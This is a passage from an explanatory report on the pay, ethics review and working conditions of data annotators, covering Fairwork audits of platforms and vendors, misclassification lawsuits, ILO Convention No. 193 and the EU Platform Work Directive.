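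Cutting the pay is a poor remedy. The videos are just as disturbing at $10 an hour, and if the board thinks the risk is unreasonable, it should refuse the study whatever it pays. A lower rate would also tend to put off people with other options and leave those who need the money most, which is hard to reconcile with the Belmont principle of justice. A better remedy is to show applicants a sample first and pay them for their time if they stop. A bonus paid only for finishing is more likely than a high hourly rate to keep people working when they want to stop.

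There is little evidence on how often high pay tempts annotators to accept dangerous work. The pay experiments that Dube and colleagues reanalysed involved small tasks for small sums, so they are a weak guide to well-paid work with violent material.

Underpayment is much better documented than overpayment, so a board that checks only for overpayment misses the more common problem. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to ethical research on language models, calls very low wages, "often below $2 an hour", the most striking problem with crowdwork. It adds that unpaid "invisible" labour makes the problem worse.

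### What the conferences require

Conferences can set rules for research that the Common Rule doesn't cover, because company researchers want to publish too. The NeurIPS code of ethics (2026) requires authors to pay crowdworkers and contractors at least the minimum hourly rate in the region where they work. Authors whose research involves direct interaction with human participants must also follow their institution's review process. If there isn't one, an informal equivalent is enough, such as a review by the authors' peers. A company without an ethics board can apparently comply by asking some of its own staff to review the research, though they are hardly independent.

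NeurIPS may reject a paper that breaks the code or revoke its publication. It may also inform the authors' institutions, share the authors' names with other conferences and impose sanctions at future conferences. It can investigate at any time and asks people to report violations to a hotline, but an annotator who never learns who the client was can't report the resulting paper.

Authors must also complete a checklist, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question with a short justification. The current version asks for "details about compensation (if any)". An older NeurIPS checklist asked for the estimated hourly wage, and in 2024 ICML, another machine-learning conference, asked for that and the total spent on participants. The older question was better because readers can't work out hourly pay from a total or a price per task alone.

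The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on language processing, asks for more. The checklist of ACL Rolling Review, its shared reviewing service, covers:

- the full instructions, including any warnings about risks
- how the authors recruited and paid people, and whether the pay was adequate for where they live
- whether and how the authors obtained consent
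- whether an ethics board approved the study or declared it exempt
- the annotators' basic demographics and location

Authors may answer "no" to any of these if they give a proper reason, and a "no" is not in itself grounds for rejection. A paper faces rejection without review only if its authors systematically fail to provide either the information or a justification. So the checklist mainly requires disclosure. Authors who say they never asked a board have completed it correctly, although a reviewer may still object.

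EMNLP, one of ACL's conferences, threatens harsher treatment for other offences. Its *Call for Main Conference Papers* warns that authors who violate ACL's publication-ethics policy may be unable to present papers there in 2026 and 2027. It mentions invented citations and papers written entirely by AI, but it isn't clear that the ban would apply to someone who underpaid annotators.

### What papers actually disclose

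The most useful count of disclosures predates these checklists. Shmueli and colleagues reviewed all 6,776 papers from 16 leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Only 122 of these, or 17 per cent, discussed pay, and some of those said only that the pay was ethical or what the dataset cost. Fourteen, or 2 per cent, mentioned an ethics board's approval or exemption.

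Some authors who didn't mention pay or review may have handled both properly and seen no reason to say so. The share of crowdsourcing papers that mentioned pay rose from 7 per cent in 2015 to 23 per cent in 2020, but only five of the 180 papers from 2020 mentioned a review board. There seems to be no comparable count for later years, so how much the checklists have improved matters is unknown. It should be easier to find out now, because EMNLP began publishing authors' completed checklists with their papers in 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

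Three papers from late 2026 give some idea of how much disclosures still vary. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) ran a study much like the joke example. They recruited 104 people on Prolific to rate the harmfulness of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Sixty of them first talked to a chatbot about their own experiences, so that the researchers could see whether this changed their judgements.

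Munir and colleagues report that they paid participants 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, that their institution's ethics board approved the study, and that participants gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. They also admit that the study imposed an emotional burden, since several participants described discrimination or insecure immigration status. They say they tried to limit this burden, for instance by ending each conversation after five turns. Their ethics statement gives readers enough information to judge how participants were treated, although it compares the pay with the platform's minimum and not with the legal minimum where participants lived.

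For *V-CAPE*, Melekhov, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each of 40,000 image pairs to check whether AI-edited images of sofas and other products matched the originals. The team, mostly Amazon researchers, says the vendor follows local wage laws, charges workers no recruitment fees, and caps the working week at 60 hours including overtime. But it doesn't name the vendor, the annotators' country or the hourly rate, so readers can't tell what pay those laws guaranteed. The team doesn't mention an ethics review either, though product photos are unlikely to distress annotators.

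Disclosure about annotators can be incomplete even when the material is disturbing. For *A3Bench*, Baker, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) had annotators watch short video clips, 2,234 of them showing aggressive behaviour, and identify the aggressor, the victim and any bystanders. They answer "yes" to the NeurIPS checklist question about whether the paper includes the instructions and details of any compensation, but their justification covers only the instructions and how they ran the work. The paper refers to a "team member" rechecking labels, so the annotators may have been colleagues who received no separate pay, but the checklist answer doesn't make this clear.

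The next question on the checklist is about risks to participants and ethics review. Baker and colleagues answer "not applicable", reasoning that the annotators labelled public videos and weren't themselves the subject of research. Kaushik and colleagues would probably agree with that classification, but readers can't tell from it whether anyone warned the annotators about the violence or let them skip a clip.

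The same answer is harder to defend for another 34 people, who took an anonymous multiple-choice test on the videos. If the purpose was to measure how well humans do, the results were about the participants. Baker and colleagues point out that they collected no identifying information. At an American university like theirs, that may well qualify a study for exemption, but the ethics board makes that decision.

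## The view that companies should meet voluntary, audited standards

A company that doesn't need an ethics board's approval can still adopt its own rules. On this view, clients and vendors should commit to published standards for pay and working conditions and let outsiders check whether they meet them.

The main argument is that companies can act faster than legislatures, and across borders. A client can raise its rates next month for annotators in both Kenya and the Philippines without waiting for a new law in either country. It can also pay a living wage to self-employed annotators, whom minimum-wage laws usually don't cover. By contrast, the ILO convention took two annual rounds of negotiation and binds only the countries that ratify it.

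Clients also cause many of the problems. The Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021) is a white paper from a non-profit group that brings together AI companies, researchers and campaigners. It points out that engineers, data scientists and project managers affect annotators' working conditions when they choose a vendor, write instructions, set a price or reject work. The group held workshops with more than 30 people from annotation companies, AI developers and labour organisations, and found that even well-meaning clients had little guidance to follow.

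### The Partnership on AI's five guidelines

The Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* fill two pages. They ask clients to:

1. pay every annotator at least the local living wage
2. run a pilot before the full project
3. choose annotators who suit the task
4. test the instructions and training materials on annotators first
5. give annotators a clear way to ask questions, report problems and contest rejected work

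The client uses the pilot to convert a living wage into a piece rate. Suppose the living wage is $4 an hour and people in the pilot finish 40 labels an hour, counting time spent reading instructions, training and checking their work. The client should then pay 10 cents a label. If annotators manage only 32 labels an hour in the main project, the rate should rise to 12.5 cents.

Clients should also pay for all completed work unless there is obvious abuse or fraud. An annotator who honestly misread the guidelines, as two people did in the sentiment study, would still earn the full rate. This seems right, since the client wrote the guidelines and could have caught the misreading in a pilot.

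The guidelines include no audit and no penalty, so their effect depends on what each client does with them.

### How DeepMind put the guidelines into practice

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the first company to work with the Partnership on AI to adopt its standards. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) explains that DeepMind already had an ethics committee with an outside chair, which reviewed studies of human participants much as a university board would. The committee's rules didn't fit annotation, because research participants must be free to leave and their payment can't depend on completing a task successfully, whereas clients usually pay annotators for the tasks they complete.

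At DeepMind, every team whose work involves people fills in the same form. Studies of participants go to the ethics committee, and annotation projects go to staff from five teams, including legal and security, who review them against the guidelines. A team with a strong reason can ask for an exception, but never to the living wage or to the rule that annotators must be able to contact the researchers.

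This avoids much of the argument about whether annotators are human subjects, because someone reviews the project either way. But the review of annotation projects was less independent. Everyone who did it worked for DeepMind, the client, whereas the ethics committee had an outside chair.

DeepMind added a ban on mass rejections without a reason and agreed to use vendors only in regions where annotators receive cash instead of gift cards or vouchers. A Nigerian worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk told Fairwork that they would rather have money in a bank account than gift cards.

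The living wage was harder to put into practice. Some platforms tell the client only which country an annotator lives in, although the cost of living can vary a lot within a country. Platforms also don't always make it easy to vary pay by location within a project. DeepMind told its researchers to use the most precise location they had, or the national average if they knew only the country. An annotator in an expensive capital could therefore earn less than the local living wage, even under a rule with no exceptions.

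Some researchers worried that the guidelines would take time and money. DeepMind's leaders concluded that clear rules would save time, and that better data would reduce costs in the long run. Two research teams tried the process first, and Jindal reports that early reactions were generally positive.

Those reactions came from the people buying the data, and the organisation reporting them had helped to design the process. The reactions are decent evidence that a large laboratory can adopt such rules without much trouble, but they don't show whether annotators earned more.

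### Fairwork's principles and scoring

Fairwork, the Oxford and Berlin project, provides the outside check that the guidelines lack. It assesses vendors against its five AI Principles, each with two thresholds worth one point apiece.

| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | At least the local minimum wage | At least the local living wage |
| Fair conditions | Safe working conditions | Paid leave and a safety net |
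| Fair contracts | Decent contracts | Secure and continuous work |
| Fair management | Fair treatment and due process | Clear systems for data, explanations and appeals |
| Fair representation | Freedom of association and a collective voice | Democratic governance or collective bargaining |

A company can earn the second point only if it has the first. For the first pay point, annotators must earn the minimum wage after costs such as software and internet access. Working time includes compulsory training, qualification tests and unavoidable waiting. A company that pays piece rates must base its time estimates on a typical worker, not the fastest.

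Some of the other conditions would help people in the earlier examples a great deal. A company whose annotators handle disturbing material must provide special safeguards or turn the project down. Clients should also explain what the work is for. Had they done so, Katya would at least have known what she was helping to build.

To assess a company, Fairwork's researchers read public documents, including contracts and policies, then meet managers and ask for internal documents. They also interview or survey workers to find out whether the company does what its policies promise.

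The researchers then propose a score, and outside reviewers independently score an anonymised summary of the evidence. Together they agree on a provisional score and show it to the company, which can send more evidence before Fairwork sets the final score. Companies often also change their policies at this stage.

Fairwork awards a point only when it has enough proof that a company met the threshold. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it makes low scores hard to interpret. A company could score 0 because its conditions are terrible or because its managers didn't respond to Fairwork.

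### The 2025 ratings of 16 platforms

Fairwork based its 2025 platform ratings on a separate set of principles for online work. These principles have the same structure but are less demanding on pay, since a platform can earn both pay points without paying a living wage. A platform's score therefore can't be compared directly with a vendor's.

The researchers surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. They sought up to 70 people on each global platform and at least 30 on each regional one, and did not try to build a representative sample.

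Scores ranged from 0 to 8 out of 10. ComeUp, Elharefa and Translated scored 8, and Creative Words and Terawork scored 7. All five mainly offer freelance jobs or translation. The platforms better known for annotation and other small data tasks did worse:

- Prolific: 5
- Appen: 3
- Remotasks: 2
- Clickworker: 1
- Amazon Mechanical Turk: 0
- Microworkers: 0

Fairwork suggests that charities could commit to using only platforms that score at least 7, which would rule out all six.

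Only ComeUp, Elharefa, Terawork and Translated earned the point for paying the local minimum wage. No platform earned the point for collective governance, which a platform can earn by letting workers run it or by dealing formally with a union or similar body.

Fairwork also counted 56 changes by eight platforms since its previous report in July 2023, which had recorded 17. Some could matter a good deal to annotators. Remotasks told Fairwork that its base pay for each task now covers the time spent loading and reading it. Prolific pays people for answering screening questions, and Terawork prohibits clients from using work they have rejected.

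Fairwork estimates that the changes will affect about two million workers. That is the number of people registered on the eight platforms, so it presumably includes many who rarely log in.

Remotasks made 11 of the changes and still scored only 2. Its owner, Scale AI, called the evaluation "overly subjective in key areas" and complained that the score left out much of its progress. Scale is right that the score can leave out progress, though subjectivity may not be the reason. A platform must meet five conditions to earn the first contract point, and one that meets four gets the same 0 as one that meets none. Remotasks introduced 30 days' notice of contract changes, for example, but Fairwork thought it had only partly dealt with terms that discourage legal action.

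By contrast, the Egyptian platform Elharefa went from a score of 1 to 8 after making 14 changes, nearly all to its written terms and policies. These included a minimum-wage policy and an appeals process. Fairwork warns that the rules are new and that someone needs to check whether they help workers in practice.

Mahmoud, an Egyptian student who works on Elharefa and other platforms, told Fairwork that clients sometimes disappear without paying and that Elharefa does not resolve disputes effectively. He may have been describing the platform before it changed its terms. Even so, his account is a reason to check, because it is hard to reconcile with a score of 8 if the score is supposed to describe how the platform treats people now.

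The same problem affects the figure for the minimum wage. Three of the four successful platforms had adopted minimum-wage policies after talking to Fairwork. Translated had no formal policy but provided evidence that most of its workers earned the minimum. Translated's evidence is better, because a platform can announce a minimum rate without enforcing it.

Workers' answers also suggest that written rules often fail. Across all the platforms, 31 per cent of those surveyed said they had experienced non-payment, and 38 per cent late payment. Fairwork concludes that many payment rules are missing or don't work properly. To find out whether the 56 changes helped, it would need to repeat the survey once the new rules had been in force for a while.

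### The audits of Appen, Sama and Tinkogroup

Fairwork can rate a platform without the company's approval because researchers can recruit survey participants through the platform's own website, as they did on 11 of the 16 platforms. A vendor can keep researchers out of its office much more easily than a platform can keep them off its site.

Appen let Fairwork researchers visit its site in Imus, near Manila, where about 1,400 people processed data (Fairwork, 2025). The researchers surveyed 129 of them and interviewed 14. Managers helped advertise the survey, but workers signed up on a separate page that told them not to give a work email address.

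Appen scored 4 out of 10. It earned one point for paying the minimum wage, two for management and one for giving workers a collective voice. It missed the second pay point after a dispute with Fairwork over how to apply the local living wage.

Appen made 15 changes during the assessment, several of which went beyond paperwork. It gave content moderators ten extra days of paid leave a year, stopped using software that could monitor remote workers' screens, and set up a monthly forum whose members elect its leaders. It also removed a clause that had allowed it to collect data on who belonged to a trade union.

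Appen can still send annotators home without pay when a client has less work, which it calls "mandatory time off". Annotators still get no paid leave in their first year, so some who fell ill had to make up the time on their rest days. Managers described paid leave for everyone and permanent contracts as near-term goals.

The full management score of 2 out of 2 also calls for some caution. Fairwork found suitable policies and an appeals process, and workers generally thought the policies were effective. But Carlos, a long-serving annotator, said he had seen people lose their jobs after complaining. His account alone doesn't refute the other evidence, but someone who saw only the score wouldn't know about the job losses he described.

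Sama is the best test of whether audits lead to lasting change, because Fairwork reassessed the company after its first audit. Sama markets itself as a "responsible AI" company and has faced lawsuits over content moderation it used to do for Meta. In 2023 it invited Fairwork to assess its offices in Kenya and Uganda, and the first evaluation gave it no points. Sama then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments, which raised its score to 5 that year.

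In the follow-up, Fairwork (2025) gave Sama a new score of 3 and could not confirm that it had carried out seven of the 24. For example, Sama had not made one-year contracts the default, as it had promised, although it did start matching contracts to the length of the project. Sama agreed to take part but did not allow site visits or a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found 32 current and recent workers through unions, other organisations and social media.

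The fall from 5 to 3 doesn't show that conditions got worse, because this time Fairwork gave no credit for promises that had not yet led to real improvements. Fairwork reports that some conditions had improved. It withheld the living-wage point because Sama's calculation left dependants out of the cost of food. Sama also lost the point for paid leave and a safety net because these didn't cover workers on casual contracts.

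Even then, Fairwork didn't apply the stricter rule to everything. Workers said they sometimes did compulsory tasks, such as attending meetings and correcting their work, outside paid hours. Sama rewrote its overtime policy so that this time would count, and Fairwork accepted the new policy as enough for the minimum-wage point. The next audit would need to check whether supervisors follow it.

Sama made another 22 changes or commitments during the follow-up. One raised the company's lowest monthly salary in Kenya from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings, about 2.3 per cent, or roughly $5. The new policy on freedom of association is harder to judge, since one worker told Fairwork, "Freedom of speech is there on paper but not in practice".

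Tinkogroup is far smaller, with about 55 contractors working remotely, mostly from Ukraine. For Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026), 23 of them completed a survey and eight of those gave interviews. That is a much larger share of the workforce than at Appen.

The company made 15 changes during an assessment from December 2025 to February 2026, faster than most legislatures could have acted. It adopted policies on health and safety, fair treatment and workers' data, and removed a 10 per cent cap on annual pay rises.

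But the documents changed faster than working conditions did. Workers earned about 17,000 hryvnias a month on average, nearly twice the legal minimum but less than local estimates of a living wage, and they had no sick pay. Contractors with three years' service can now ask for a review of their employment status, but Tinkogroup doesn't have to agree and can withdraw the policy at any time.

Fairwork did not publish a score for Tinkogroup. Its report describes public scores as a source of accountability but explains that reports need not disclose them. A client choosing between Tinkogroup and Appen therefore has to compare the written findings, which few busy clients are likely to do.

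### Who volunteers and whether the changes last

The vendors that agree to an audit are probably not typical. Sama and Humans in the Loop are both certified B Corporations, a label for companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. Humans in the Loop is a Bulgarian social enterprise that offers labelling work to refugees, and it changed some of its policies after its own audit by Fairwork (2025). Companies like these have an ethical reputation to protect, which gives them much more reason to invite researchers in than a vendor that has no such reputation and whose clients care only about price.

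If companies that volunteer for audits tend to be better than average, the vendors that refused would probably score even lower on average than Appen's 4 and Sama's 3. This is only an inference, and some companies may have refused simply because an audit takes up managers' time.

Competition also limits what a company can do voluntarily. A vendor that raises wages may lose contracts to one that doesn't, which is the problem Snyder's manufacturer Debbie faced. Fairwork describes a "race to the bottom" among platforms for much the same reason. A large client can do more, because it can require every vendor bidding for its work to meet the same standard and can pay them enough to meet it.

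Fairwork has reasonable replies to the complaint that it rewards paperwork. It argues that workers can hold a platform to written rules. When a platform closes an annotator's account without explanation, the annotator is better off if the terms promise one. Fairwork can also re-audit a platform and lower its score, as it did with Sama. Without the second audit, clients might still be relying on Sama's score of 5 and on seven promises that nobody had checked.

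The return visit is the stronger reply, but it depends on the company allowing access. Sama restricted access the second time, when Fairwork most needed to see whether the new policies worked. Fairwork could reduce this problem by requiring site visits and an independent survey for any rating that a company uses in its marketing.

### How certification works and who pays for it

Fairwork now offers certification, which is meant to bring clients into the process as well as vendors. Fairwork's *Certification Pathways* sets out four phases:

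1. Fairwork maps the client's supply chain, interviews workers and audits conditions.
2. Fairwork and the client agree on a plan to fix the problems.
3. The client and its suppliers carry out the plan, with training from Fairwork.
4. Fairwork returns after 12 to 24 months to check the results.

A client can stop after the first two phases and treat them as a one-off audit. According to Fairwork's *Certification FAQs*, the full process typically takes six to 12 months, plus the wait for the follow-up.

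The "Fairwork Endorsed" badge requires a successful follow-up audit, so it is evidence that something has improved. The "Fairwork Onboard" badge comes much earlier and shows only that the client has started the process. Someone who sees it on a company's website could easily mistake it for proof of good conditions.

The audit report at the end of the first phase is confidential, and clients decide with Fairwork how to publicise the results. This confidentiality may persuade nervous companies to take part, but annotators might never learn what an audit of their own workplace found. Amazon, by contrast, could not keep Mechanical Turk's score of 0 private.

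Fairwork discloses who funds its published research. The German development ministry funds the project through GIZ, and Fairwork states that neither Appen nor Tinkogroup paid it for their assessments.

It is less clear who pays for certification. Fairwork doesn't name a funder or give a price in its description of the process. It does call the companies "clients" there, and its home page offers them a free consultation, which suggests that they pay for what follows. If so, Fairwork earns money from the companies it judges and has a reason to keep them happy. Many auditors work this way, but buyers who rely on the badge should be able to find out whether Fairwork does. Fairwork could settle the matter by publishing its fees and the results of every certification audit, including the failures.

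In the 2025 ratings, Fairwork calls on governments to step in rather than claiming that voluntary standards are enough. It writes that the low scores show "what happens when an industry is left to regulate itself".

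## The view that labour law should set the standard

Fairwork's call for governments to step in reflects a wider view that annotation is work like any other, so labour law should set the minimum terms. Someone who is paid to outline pedestrians in images follows instructions, must meet a quality target and produces labels that a client profits from. If the law protects people who do this in an office in Nairobi, it's hard to see why it shouldn't also protect people who do it at home in Caracas.

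Public rules are easier to check than a company's own promises. Sama's living wage calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants, which Fairwork reported only after auditing the company. Anyone can look up Kenya's minimum wage, and Kenyan voters can replace a government that sets it too low.

A law also binds vendors that would never agree to an audit, which helps the better ones compete. Debbie, the manufacturer in Snyder's example, would go out of business if she alone raised wages. If the law made her local competitors raise theirs too, none of them could undercut her by paying less.

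Supporters add that it shouldn't matter how the contract labels workers, because the platform writes the contract. If calling people self-employed were enough to avoid the minimum wage, any employer could do so by rewording its contracts. Taxpayers also lose out. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), writing for Human Rights Watch, cite a European Commission estimate of up to €4 billion a year in uncollected taxes and social insurance contributions. This loss counts against the argument that freely accepted terms are fair, which requires that the deal harm nobody else.

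Not everyone who annotates data should be an employee. A radiologist who sets her own fees and labels scans for several hospitals may be running a business. Courts therefore need a way to tell her apart from someone who is self-employed only on paper.

### How courts test for misclassification

California's test matters most for the American data companies, since several of them, including Scale AI and Mercor, have their headquarters in San Francisco. Courts there usually apply the "ABC test", which treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

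- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind

A bakery that hires a plumber easily passes part B of the ABC test, because plumbing is outside its usual business. A company that sells annotation and hires annotators clearly has trouble passing. It would probably reply that its real business is software that connects experts with clients. Uber made a similar argument about its drivers, and a California court rejected it in 2020. Voters later exempted app-based drivers from the test, but not annotators.

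Katya's work for Mercor would raise doubts about the other parts too, because she had to install monitoring software and was a former content marketer with no annotation business of her own. California exempts lawyers, accountants and some other licensed professionals when they practise their profession, and courts judge them by an older test that weighs many factors. But a lawyer who writes grading criteria for a chatbot may not be practising law.

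Under federal wage law, courts look at "economic reality", meaning whether the worker depends on the company or is in business for herself. They weigh the company's control, the worker's investment and skill, her chance to make a profit through her own decisions, how permanent the relationship is and how central the work is to the company. An annotator is more likely to count as an employee if she can't negotiate her rate, and less likely if she works on a single two-day project. No factor is decisive, so the result is hard to predict.

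The companies' best argument against employee status is usually that annotators can refuse any task and log off whenever they like. In December 2020 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who checked product displays in shops and petrol stations for a crowd platform was an employee. He was free to refuse each job, but the platform's rating system gave people who kept accepting jobs better access to work. A mother in Caracas who logs in at 4 a.m. to find annotation tasks would have a weaker case, because competition from other workers determines her hours and the platform can say it never asked her to work at that time.

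### The lawsuits against Scale AI and Surge AI

In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former worker for Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier, filed a class action in San Francisco. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the complaint alleges that Outlier recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce their pay. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers against both companies, filed a similar suit against Surge AI in the same court in May 2025. Both suits allege that the companies deliberately misclassified workers and failed to pay the minimum wage.

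Scale AI is paying $12.5 million over the misclassification claims, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post on the blog of the employment law firm King & Siegel. How much each person receives depends on how many people share the money. Before legal fees, an equal split would give $1,250 each to 10,000 people or $125 each to 100,000. A settlement also isn't a ruling on whether the annotators were employees, so annotators who sue later can't rely on it as a precedent.

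Employees can have wage disputes too. On 9 May 2025 Chloe Agape, a New Yorker whom Scale AI had hired first as a contractor and later as a full-time employee, sued the company and its contracting firm HireArt, alleging wage theft. Gazetteer SF, a local news site, reported that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale AI the same day, which it had begun under President Biden. Dropping an investigation doesn't clear a company, but it leaves annotators more dependent on private lawyers.

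State and local authorities can still act. San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the staffing app WorkWhile for misclassification in June 2024, and in January 2026 the court approved a partial judgment that requires WorkWhile to compensate drivers. No public authority seems to have taken an annotator's case that far.

California's wage laws mainly protect people who work in California, so even a clear victory there would do little for Scale AI's annotators in Colombia or Kenya.

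### What Convention No. 193 covers

The ILO convention is meant to set minimum rules across borders. The International Labour Conference adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each country has four votes, cast individually by two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate. RIPESS (2026), an international network that promotes cooperatives and the wider "solidarity economy", lists the United States and New Zealand as the governments that voted against. Eleven governments abstained, including Germany, the UK, Bangladesh and India. India's abstention could matter a good deal because many annotators live there.

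The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a person or company that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request. The work can be online or in a particular place, and the worker can be employed or self-employed. Human Rights Watch gives data labelling as an example of such work.

A website that only carries job advertisements is probably outside this definition. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, bases this reading on the record of the negotiations. He is a labour law professor who helped the workers' side in those negotiations, so his more generous interpretations need some caution, but this one narrows the convention. A platform like Mechanical Turk does much more than carry advertisements, since it also processes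 payments and records each worker's approved and rejected tasks.

Governments can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers under Article 2, but only where "special problems of a substantial nature" arise. They must consult employers and workers first, explain the exclusion to the ILO and, where practicable, extend protection to the excluded group over time.

### Employment status and pay

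Article 9 requires governments to ensure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they actually work and are paid. It doesn't presume that anyone is an employee. De Stefano lists signs that a "self-employed" label may be false: the worker can't negotiate the price, build up her own clients, choose her methods or get work independently of the platform. At least some of these signs would apply to most annotators on crowd platforms.

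Employment status matters most in the rules on pay. Article 10 guarantees employees at least the minimum wage, if their country has one, and tips don't count towards it. For the self-employed, governments need only "give consideration" to a similar measure, so a government can comply by considering one and deciding against it.

A summary in the National Law Review lists the minimum wage among protections that apply to all platform workers whatever their status, but the text of Article 10 doesn't support that. De Stefano sees governments' duty to consider the question as a clear step forward, because international labour standards have seldom dealt with self-employed people's pay. That may be true, but an annotator can't use that duty to claim a specific wage, such as $5 an hour, in court.

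The rest of the convention depends less on status:

| Protection | Platform employee | Self-employed platform worker |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage (Article 10) | Required, if the country has one | Government must consider it |
| Prompt payment in full of money due (Article 10) | Required | Required |
| Clear information on pay and deductions (Article 11) | Required | Required |
| Social security (Article 12) | Same terms as other employees | Same terms as other self-employed people |
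| Notice of automated systems (Article 13) | Required | Required |
| Explanation and review of automated decisions (Article 15) | Required | Required, but details may vary with status |
| Ban on unlawful deactivation (Article 17) | Required | Required |

### Automated decisions, data and deactivation

Article 13 requires platforms to tell people before they start whether automated systems will monitor or evaluate them or make decisions about their work, and how far this affects their conditions or access to tasks. Article 14 gives governments a general duty to ensure that platforms use such systems responsibly. De Stefano argues that this should include bargaining with workers over how the systems set pay and assign tasks, which goes well beyond the article's wording.

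If an automated system makes a significant decision against an annotator, Article 15 lets her ask for a written explanation. She can also ask for a review if the decision stops money due to her, suspends her account or ends her engagement. The platform must ensure "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano thinks this means a person who can look at the facts and reverse the decision, since running the same software again would probably produce the same result. But this isn't explicit in the text. The negotiators had planned to publish more detailed guidance in a separate recommendation, but ran out of time.

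The spokespeople for employers and workers settled Articles 14, 15 and 17 in private, along with the rules on self-employed people's pay and on which country's law applies. A court therefore has less of a record to help it interpret ambiguous phrases in these articles.

Article 16 limits how platforms can use workers' personal data and gives them a right to ask for access to it, corrections and deletion. For example, De Stefano says a platform couldn't use the data to predict who might organise a union.

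Article 17 bans deactivating accounts on discriminatory or "otherwise unlawful" grounds, but what counts as unlawful depends on other law. De Stefano would include arbitrary and bad-faith decisions. If a country's courts reject that reading, a platform there might be able to close an account for a trivial reason as long as it explains the reason when asked.

### How the convention would apply to three annotators

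If Venezuela ratified the convention, its government would have to check whether the mother in Caracas was really an employee of Remotasks. If she was, she would gain a binding right to Venezuela's minimum wage, but that right would be useless to her, because the minimum wage stood at 130 bolívares a month from 2022 and was worth less than a dollar by late 2025.

If she remained self-employed, Remotasks would have to give her clear information about her pay and promptly pay her what it owed. This might not help when a reviewer rejects her morning's work. The convention defines payment as the amount due under national law, a collective agreement or the contract, so if the contract makes payment conditional on approval, the platform can say that nothing is due. Article 15 covers only automated decisions, so it wouldn't help if a human reviewer rejected the work.

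Sama's employees in its Nairobi office have a right to Kenya's minimum wage with or without the convention. Whether the convention adds anything depends on how the office runs. Sama might be a digital labour platform if software assigns and scores the tasks, but it probably isn't if supervisors hand them out. It could also be an "intermediary" if it supplied staff to someone else's platform, and Article 24 would then require Kenya to decide which duties fall on Sama and which on the platform. An AI developer that only buys finished labels is neither a platform nor an intermediary, although Kenyan courts have been considering whether Meta can be liable to its contractors' workers on other grounds.

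The university study is the hardest case. Prolific organises paid online tasks, so people who label the sentiment of sentences on it are plausibly platform workers. It's less clear that the 104 people who rated posts for Munir and colleagues were providing a "service", especially the 60 who first discussed their own experiences with a chatbot. The convention doesn't mention research. If it covered these raters, it would give them rights to information about pay and automated systems, but it wouldn't replace the ethics board, because it has no rule on informed consent. It wouldn't cover volunteers whom a researcher recruits with a poster on campus.

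None of these cases would give the annotator a right to know whose model she is training, so Katya's managers could still refer to the company only as "the client". Article 18 entitles workers to information about their terms and conditions, and Article 24 also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

### When the convention takes effect

The convention comes into force 12 months after the ILO registers ratifications by two countries. It then binds each additional country 12 months after that country's ratification. No country appears to have completed ratification by early December 2026, so the convention can't bind any country before December 2027.

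Lemos and Carvalho (2026) report in *Governo envia ao Congresso proposta de ratificação da Convenção 193 da OIT* that Brazil's government sent the convention to Congress for ratification in November 2026, and that it needs 60 per cent of the votes in both houses. The law firm Littler, in *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, thinks ratification is unlikely in the United States and more likely in many European countries. Germany and the UK may need persuading, since both abstained.

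After ratifying the convention, governments must put its rules into national law or practice. Le Poidevin, a Reuters reporter, notes that the ILO can't enforce the convention itself. ILO members can submit complaints, which may lead to investigations and put pressure on a government. An annotator who is owed money will still need a local court or labour inspector willing to act.

### The European Union's directive

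The EU has gone further for people who work within its borders. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law.

Its best-known rule is a presumption of employment. If a platform controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Putting the burden of proof on the platform helps annotators, who rarely know how its software allocates tasks or sets pay. Simet and Bacciarelli cite the European Commission's estimate that platforms wrongly treat one in five of their workers as independent contractors.

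The presumption is weaker than the Commission first intended. Its 2021 proposal listed five signs of control, any two of which would have triggered the presumption. The final version leaves each country to decide which facts show control. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* concludes that the presumption is no longer as central to the directive as it was supposed to be.

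Somebody also has to invoke the presumption of employment. The European Trade Union Confederation's manual for unions (ETUC, 2026) explains how to trigger it and includes a template leaflet that begins "Think you might be bogus self-employed?" An annotator who works alone and never sees such a leaflet may remain classified as self-employed for years.

The directive is stricter than the convention on automated decisions. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, whereas the convention lets software decide and gives the worker a review on request. The directive also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and to provide a private channel where workers can talk to each other, and it bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state.

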